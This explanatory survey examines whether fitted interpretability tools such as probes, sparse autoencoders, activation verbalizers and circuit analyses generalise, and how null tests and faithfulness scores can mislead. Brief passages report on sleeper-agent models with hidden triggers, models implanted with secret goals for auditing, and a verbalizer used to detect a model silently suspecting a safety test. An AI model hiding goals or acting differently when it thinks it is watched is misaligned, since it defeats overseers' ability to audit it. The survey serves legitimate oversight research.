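# Whether interpretability methods trained on a model's internals give explanations that generalise

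## Fitted interpretability methods and the four ways they may need to generalise

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. In a large language model, that computation consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can read unaided, so researchers often build a second system to interpret them. They run text through the model, record the numbers, and fit the second system to the recordings. Its output may indicate that a sentence is positive in sentiment, that a few components carry out a particular task, or that the model is treating a conversation as a test.

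A fitted method is any interpretability method whose parameters or parts a researcher chose by training or search on the internals of the model under study, called the target model. The simplest is a classifier with a few thousand weights. The most elaborate are language models that take the target model's internals as input and answer in English. Researchers fit every fitted method to one model's internals on particular text, then want to draw conclusions about that model in general. They disagree about how often this is justified.

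### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Through a mechanism called attention, the computation at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that, as a result, when a question follows a passage in a prompt, information from the passage must pass through the positions of the question and the answer cue before it can affect the answer.

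Most fitted methods read what researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, the vector with which the model first encodes a token. After three layers, then, the stream at one position is

h₃ = e + o₁ + o₂ + o₃

where e is the embedding and each o is what one layer added. A layer reads from this running sum and writes by adding its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own. It runs to hundreds of numbers in a small model and can reach tens of thousands in a large one, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. That is why a snapshot from a single layer and position can contain so much about the text so far.

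### A probe fitted to 100 reviews

Take 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative. Feed each one to the model, pick a layer, and save the activation at the last token. Each review is now a list x of, say, 4,096 numbers with a label attached. A linear probe consists of 4,096 weights, w, and an offset, b, which turn the activation into a score:

s = w · x + b

A score above zero counts as "positive". Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the scores give the correct labels. One quick method is to subtract the average activation for negative examples from the average for positive ones, use the difference as w, and put the boundary halfway between the two averages. The vector w is then a direction in activation space that is supposed to represent a concept. Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change its score, as Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer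 from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, built almost exactly this probe in each of 11 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On 500 further reviews, the probes' accuracy averaged 89.5% and ranged from 67% to 96%, where guessing would give 50%. Concluding from these results that the models represent sentiment, and that the probes have found where, would conflate at least four claims.

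### Four questions

The most modest claim is that the probe will work on new prompts, such as restaurant reviews, sarcastic reviews or reviews in French. It succeeds if its accuracy stays close to the original figure on text that the researcher did not choose for its likeness to the first hundred. A probe that scores 90% on film reviews and 55% on hotel reviews has failed, and so has one that marks "not bad at all" as negative. There is some reason for optimism about sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted a direction on just 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, and its extreme values looked sensible even on the opening of Harry Potter in French. They warn that such inspection is no substitute for a statistical test.

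New behaviours are a harder case because the target model is doing something different, not just reading different text. In the 100 reviews, the model reads other people's opinions. An auditor might want the same probe to detect hostility while the model writes a reply to a customer, or to detect a habit of flattery that nobody had in mind when collecting the reviews. The probe has generalised if its score turns negative as the model writes a hostile reply, but not if the score tracks only the tone of the customer's message, however well the probe does on reviews.

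Developers also keep training their models, which changes the weights and activations, so the old w may no longer point the right way. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes that probes normally need retraining at every upgrade, which means collecting labels and activations again. For the sentiment probe, success on a later version means that the original w and b still sort the reviews. A probe can pass this test even when the explanation built on it is out of date. Laubrock compared base models with their post-trained versions (the ones that further training had turned into assistants) on whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in all of them, so a probe's accuracy would not have revealed that several base models answered badly and that post-training corrected their answers.

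The last kind of generalisation is to a different model, and a probe cannot simply be moved from one model to another. Activations have 3,584 numbers in one of the models that Tsatsos studied and 4,096 in another, so w may be the wrong length. Matching lengths would not help much. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If the rotation turns x into Qx, the probe has to become Qw to return the same score, and two models trained separately have no reason to share a rotation.

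Saying that a probe "works in another model" might mean that a researcher can fit a translation between the two activation spaces and carry the probe through it, or that the same recipe, started afresh, finds a direction that does the same job. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes that model components could count as "the same" if they perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to similar neighbours, or occupy a similar region of the weights. Trott treats generalisation as a sampling problem, in which researchers study a few model instances and want to draw conclusions about a population, but rarely say which population. Even two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, count as two instances.

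A method that generalises in one of these ways may not generalise in the others. Tsatsos cites an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger worked well across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but it did not work across base models.

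### How a good score can mislead

Even a linear probe can overfit. Except in degenerate cases, a probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate the activations from 100 reviews under any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on the fitting data is therefore almost no evidence that the probe will generalise.

Testing the probe on new data from the same source does not remove the problem. Suppose the positive reviews were mostly of comedies and the negative ones mostly of horror films. The probe would learn whatever mixture of topic and tone best separated the two groups, and it would still score well on new reviews from the same website, because topic would predict the label there too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this pairing to make the general point that nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of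 topic without seeing cases where one changes and the other stays the same.

Verbalizers, the language models that describe activations in words, bring a further risk because they may answer from their own knowledge instead of the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, taught a verbalizer facts about invented people, such as each one's country and favourite food, but did not teach them to the target model. They then gave the verbalizer the target's activations for prompts that named those people. Those activations could not contain the facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The verbalizer, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, gave the right attribute 12% to 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain the low end of that range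 but hardly the top.

### Held-out data, baselines and interventions

Held-out data are examples that the researcher keeps out of the fitting and uses only for testing. How informative the test is depends on how these examples differ from the rest. In a study of probes for harmful requests, Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt rather than a random selection, each together with a contrast type that shares its alarming words. For example, prompts like "How can I kill a Python process?" were held out with prompts like "How can I kill a person?". A probe that had only memorised the vocabulary of the other types would do badly on this test. Data that differ in kind from the fitting data are called out-of-distribution, a term applied to data as varied as hotel reviews and photographs.

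A baseline is a simpler method without access to the information that is supposed to matter. For the sentiment probe, the obvious baseline is a classifier that counts words in the reviews without using the model. If it also reaches 89%, the probe may only be detecting words like "terrible". According to Tsatsos, a classifier given only the text does almost as well as a probe on most datasets of harmful requests. For a verbalizer, the matching baseline is a language model that gets the input text instead of the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the verbalizer gets activations from identical tokens placed after different earlier text. If its answers differ in a meaningful way, the tokens alone cannot explain the difference.

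Neither check shows whether the target model uses the information the method extracts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this problem to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Causal intervention addresses this problem by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output.

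Tigges and colleagues did so for sentiment. They paired positive and negative prompts of equal length and swapped the part of the activation along their sentiment direction between the two. When they used a direction optimised for this effect on template sentences about films, the swap reversed the model's verdict in every template pair they tested and in 53.5% of pairs built from real reviews. A direction found more simply, by subtracting averages, reversed it in 82% of template pairs and 17% of review pairs. Random directions had almost no effect. The sentiment direction therefore affects the model's verdict, but much less on real reviews than on the templates used to find it, so the results of interventions can also fail to generalise.

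Joshi and colleagues argue that even if changing some activations produces refusal on the tested prompts, the same change may not produce it on a new kind of attack, and other mechanisms may also be involved. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

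### The positions in outline

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) argue that training a verbalizer on sufficiently varied questions "imparts a general capability" to put activations into words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar view of a verbalizer that scored 84% to 93% on three classification tasks it was not trained on, where chance was 50%. Li and colleagues, however, argue that scores on the usual benchmarks may reflect the input text or the verbalizer's own knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues hold that transfer between models does occur, but depends on whether the data used to fit the map between them covered the region where the tool operates.

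These groups contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest, because they tested different things. Karvonen's group looked for new behaviours in fine-tuned copies of a model, Armstrong's moved tools from one model to another, and Li's asked whether the tests required activations at all.

### Where nobody can check the answer

This is manageable for a sentiment probe, since anyone can read the review and see whether the probe was wrong. Safety auditors cannot check their results so easily. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the company, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, used a verbalizer to look for signs that the model suspected a safety test without saying so. If the verbalizer invents a detail of the transcript, a reader can catch it by checking the transcript, but an invented claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch.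 In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say they cannot validate such readings against ground truth, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They can, however, vary how realistic a scenario looks and see whether the readings change as expected.

They also explain why the problem is worst for methods that learn from labelled answers. Researchers can train those methods only where they already know what an activation encodes, which keeps the training data narrow, but auditors want to use them where nobody knows what the activations encode. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. That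 would require the analysis to remain valid off-distribution.

When ground truth is unavailable, researchers usually train a hidden habit, secret or goal (an "implanted behaviour") into a model and test whether a method can find it. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, tested their verbalizer on 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually legible traces, which would make implanted secrets easier to read than natural ones, so 90% of the training data for these models was ordinary chat.

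A tool that finds the secret when asked directly may not help an investigator who does not know what to ask. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours and an automated investigator that can work with different sets of tools. This makes it possible to measure uplift, which is how much better the investigator does with a tool than without it. Several tools that performed well when tested alone did not improve the investigator's results, and the investigator did best with tools that do not use the model's internals.

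## Explanations found in networks with random weights

Researchers can use what statisticians call a null test to check an interpretability method, even when they don't know the right explanation for any model. They scramble the labels or the weights so that there is nothing learned to explain, then run the method as usual. If the method still scores well, the same score on a trained model is poor evidence that it has found something the model learned.

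### Probes fitted to random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied the idea to grammar. It trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word from its activation. A probe might succeed because the activation encodes grammar, or only because the activation identifies the word and the probe has learned that word's usual tag. In the second case, the grammatical knowledge is in the probe, not in ELMo.

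To measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising, they built a control task. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and applied it to each occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. If "cat" drew "preposition", it was a preposition throughout. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

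selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was very slightly more accurate on real tags, but it could have learned almost any set of tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

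*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A probe can be bad at both memorising words and reading grammar, or good at both. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example of the latter. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

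Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones now test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

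### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

A control task randomises the labels while keeping the model unchanged. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. They use no labels, so the natural null test is to randomise the model's weights instead.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the fully trained models, the same models before any training, and copies in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. To score each SAE feature, they had a language model read passages in which the feature was active and write a description of it. The language model then used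 that description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in other passages.

In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version scored noticeably higher. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token had new random noise as its embedding.

At every depth, most features from random networks responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues measured this spread as the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. This measure distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability score had not done.

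The SAEs found real structure in the random networks, which still pass along which token they received. A feature that fires on a single word is very easy to describe, so the score doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model learned to compute. Language may also be an unusually easy case because its sparse units are words, which already have meaning. The paper notes that in earlier work on chess games, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

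### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model intact and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores one direction per feature. With activity levels z (nearly all zero), directions d and an offset b, the rebuilt activation is

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

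They trained three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder can only learn which of them to use.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which text activates each feature. Training adjusts the activation threshold and the directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

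If standard scores measure how well an SAE finds real features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all of these. The scores below are for one SAE design with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
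| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. The probing test finds the features that best track a concept, such as sentiment or programming language. Here it classifies text using only the top feature, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to change the country the model assigns to Paris without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

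Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but their results support a weaker claim. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and the headline comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each one. In their own significance tests, over three layers in two models, the trained SAE did better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5, only slightly below the frozen decoder's 0.55.

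The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results but is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature direction falling within reach of one of the random starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but training can easily produce a partial one. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to it (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can rotate that component freely. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cuts the free component to about 0.31. Probing then fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so this freedom explains some of the result but probably not all of it.

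The trained SAE's margin over a partly random one is still often small, and its score alone doesn't show this. The margin is small partly because SAEs are so large that, among tens of thousands of features, a few will track any given concept by chance. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. On artificial data built from 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent. The paper presents this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

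### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions test what a network does with its activations. Causal abstraction is the most developed framework for these tests. Under this framework, a network's internal states correspond to the variables of a simpler algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the network.

Take the prompt "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Anna". A simple algorithm for such prompts has one internal variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other person. To test whether a network works this way, researchers perform an interchange intervention:

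1. They choose another prompt in which the variable has a different value, such as "Carl and Dora found a key. Carl gave it to".
2. They run the algorithm on the Anna prompt but overwrite its variable with the value from the Carl prompt. The giver is now supposedly the first person, so the algorithm outputs "Ben".
3. They run the network on both prompts and save the activations at one layer, h₁ for Anna and h₂ for Carl.
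4. They apply an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that re-expresses each activation in new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the variable.
5. They copy those few coordinates from φ(h₂) into φ(h₁), convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation.

If the network also outputs "Ben", the two agree. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which they agree. This method is also fitted, because researchers usually train φ to increase this agreement. They then measure accuracy on held-out prompts.

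Most studies restrict φ to linear maps, in effect rotations of the activation space, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some φ gives a perfect match. The conditions are that the possible inputs are countable (as texts are), that no two inputs produce the same activation, that each possible output can be reached from some activation at every layer, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

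The proof lets φ act as a lookup table. Every prompt has its own activation, so φ can handle each one separately. Swapping coordinates creates combinations that no ordinary prompt produces, but only countably many of them, while uncountably many activations lead to any given output. So φ⁻¹ can send each swapped combination to an unused activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

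A proof that such a map exists does not mean that training will find it. Experiments tested this by using a small reversible neural network as φ to match the giver algorithm to Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model learns the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Flexibility had limits in practice, since on a separate task, where a tiny network judges whether pairs of inputs are equal, accuracy for one of three candidate algorithms stayed at around 50% under every map tested.

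The held-out prompts reused names from the training prompts, so testing on them did not expose the problem. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the training and test prompts, test accuracy was low.

### What could justify a restriction on the map

The obvious reply is that φ should be less flexible. A map powerful enough to solve the task by itself will succeed on any network, just as Hewitt and Liang's larger probe could learn almost any tags. With linear maps the theorem no longer applies, and accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the restriction to linear maps, which itself needs to be justified.

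One defence appeals to the findings so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also usually rely on linear maps, and that there was then no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. However, there are apparent counterexamples in small networks, including recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The evidence is also somewhat circular, since researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear representations. The architecture gives a little independent support, because each layer reads the residual stream through matrices, which makes a linearly encoded variable directly available to the next layer. But layers also compute non-linear functions, so a later layer could decode a variable that is encoded non-linearly.

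Sutter and colleagues say their results make them lean towards the linear view, but that they cannot give a formal reason for it. They advise deciding case by case.

A more convincing defence would be to test the chosen class of maps directly, by checking that it fails on a random network and succeeds on names it was not fitted to. I think this is the only defence that doesn't rest on a general theory of how networks store information.

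### The dead salmon

In 2009 a team of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis showed brain regions apparently responding to the emotions in the pictures. A scan covers many small regions, and if each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, some will pass. The team deliberately did not correct for this.

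*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Its demonstration uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a copy of BERT, an older language model, with fully random weights. Several components of the activations correlate with sentiment at the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe predicts sentiment better than chance. The standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but it would not rule out an effect that is well above chance and yet no larger than the same method finds in a random network. A sentiment probe with 89% accuracy should therefore be compared with the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model, rather than with the 50% expected by chance.

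The proposed remedy begins with a test in which researchers apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and see where the trained network's score ranks among theirs. If that score is higher than all of theirs, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. In the paper's trial on probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Instead of randomising the whole network, researchers can re-randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained checkpoint, and each comparison rules out a different explanation for the score. Several of these take no more computation than one run of the model.

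The larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take (a linear probe, say, or a circuit) and how they will score its errors. The best explanation, e, is the one with the lowest average error over those questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of the error between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q

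A problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation achieves the minimum, and the paper argues that most interpretability problems are not identifiable. Many probes can fit the same data equally well, and large networks often contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour, so interventions can support incompatible accounts of it. When several explanations fit, researchers should report the whole set and its uncertainty rather than pick one.

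The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as limits on probe capacity and random baselines, are already statistical remedies, adopted one at a time. This is its reply to researchers who would say that better methods will fix the failures without a general statistical framework. The reply seems right about the tests, but the formal framework is harder to assess because the paper offers it as tentative and leaves open which real interpretability problems are identifiable.

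### Null tests and generalisation

A probe can pass null tests and still track the wrong property. A sentiment probe that had learned to tell comedies from horror films could easily beat both random labels and a random network, because a trained model represents genre, but fail on hotel reviews. Null tests would miss this error because they only compare a learned property with the absence of one, and failures to generalise usually involve confusing one learned property with another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

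A method can fail a null test and still generalise. The single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers will keep responding to the same words in any new text, so they describe the network accurately, though not anything it learned.

The two kinds of test are most closely related when several explanations fit the existing data equally well, because those explanations can still give different predictions on new data. A random baseline eliminates the explanations that would fit any network. To choose among the rest, researchers need to test them on cases where their predictions differ, as Sutter and colleagues did by changing the names.

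## Circuits and simplified models tested on unseen prompts

A circuit is a set of model components said to carry out one task together. The best-known circuit in a language model suits this kind of test because its discoverers described it as a three-step algorithm, and it is easy to write prompts on which that algorithm should fail.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They generated many such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

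The model gives every candidate next token a score, called a logit. The logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and it averaged 3.56. At that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. "Mary" scored higher than "John" on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task, probably because it counts a prompt as wrong whenever a third word scores highest.

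Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows this algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Their circuit for carrying it out consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. An attention head moves information between token positions, and its attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to the positions it reads from. The 26 heads fall into seven groups.

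| Group | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write down its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Use the record at "went" to supply the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Pass this on to the name movers, which then attend less to "John" |
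| Name-mover heads | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

They found these groups by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats in this version, so it has no single right answer.
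2. Choose one head and one route out of it, such as the route that leads to the output without passing through any other head.
3. Run the original prompt again, but send the head's activation from the three-name prompt along that route. Let the later parts of the model compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means that the route carried information needed for the task. Wang and colleagues found three name movers by patching the direct routes to the output. They then found four S-inhibition heads by patching the routes that determine where the name movers attend, and continued in this way back to the names. They also tested some of the roles separately. When they passed a name through the copying part of a name mover, the name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

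### The faithfulness score

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The average contains no information about which name repeats, but it preserves what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit alone. Then

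faithfulness = F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

The circuit achieves this with 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs. However, Wang and colleagues left all the feed-forward layers intact, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains how names move between positions, but not everything the model needs to choose a name.

A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so by faithfulness alone it is the better explanation. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads, which the smaller circuit lacks, took over. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest completeness test,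 in which a search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the full model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

### Prompts that repeat both names

The three-step algorithm fails on a passage like "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so step 2 removes both and leaves no name to output.

Wang and colleagues tested the full model on such passages. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the added sentence alone was not the cause. The weakness inferred from the algorithm was therefore real. But a model that followed the algorithm exactly would have no basis for choosing between the names, and the actual model still chose correctly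 on about 77% of the passages.

In 2024, researchers searched for the circuit again on prompts of this kind and found all the original heads in their original roles, with some additional input connections. The original circuit also still worked in isolation, through a mechanism they named "S2 hacking" after the second mention of the subject. This may be possible because the circuit is defined to include the heads that detect repetition only at the second "John". If everything else is set to its average activation on prompts without repeated names, nothing in the circuit detects that "Mary" also occurs twice. Isolating the circuit therefore removes the information that should interfere with it, so some of its success on these prompts may come from the test procedure.

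The list of heads has generalised to new prompts better than the description of what they do. The description matters more for prediction, because a list of 26 heads implies nothing about a new prompt without an account of how they work together.

The circuit is so well known that an AI agent that appears to rediscover it may be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5, when simply asked about the circuit, describes its name movers and S-inhibition heads. Prompts that the published work does not cover are therefore a fairer test of such agents too.

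### How the method of removal changes the score

The figure of 87% depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with several variations:

- Disabling individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When they also respected the circuit's token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. The circuit then favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.
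- Replacing activations with those from one three-name prompt, rather than an average over many, gave lower scores.
- Treating all token positions alike lowered the scores as well.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name prompts raised them.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 500%) / 2, or 288%. In the real data, the second method also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of that spread comes from dividing by numbers close to zero. But many ordinary prompts were also far from 100%, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on individual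 prompts.

Some choices about how to test a circuit have a right answer. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by disabling connections. Other choices change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros makes the transformer fail.

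Earlier work had included that connection in the correct answer and marked down three automated search methods for missing it. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and changed the correct answer to match how the methods disable connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The same ambiguity affects the indirect-object task. Replacing activations with zeros tests for every part of the model involved in outputting a name, whereas replacing them with averages over three-name prompts tests only for the parts that select the right name.

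### Repeating the search on resampled data

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. An automated search lets researchers repeat the whole process on slightly different data and check whether they get the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a date range with a later year.

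An automated search scores every connection, or edge, in the model. For a prompt x and an altered version x′, the importance of edge e is

S(e) = (output score on x when e carries its activation from x′) − (output score on x)

The output score might be the logit difference. Calculating S(e) exactly for every edge takes so many runs that researchers approximate it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes at that point. Because this sensitivity can vary between x and x′, a refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between them. Researchers then average the scores over many prompts and select a set of important edges.

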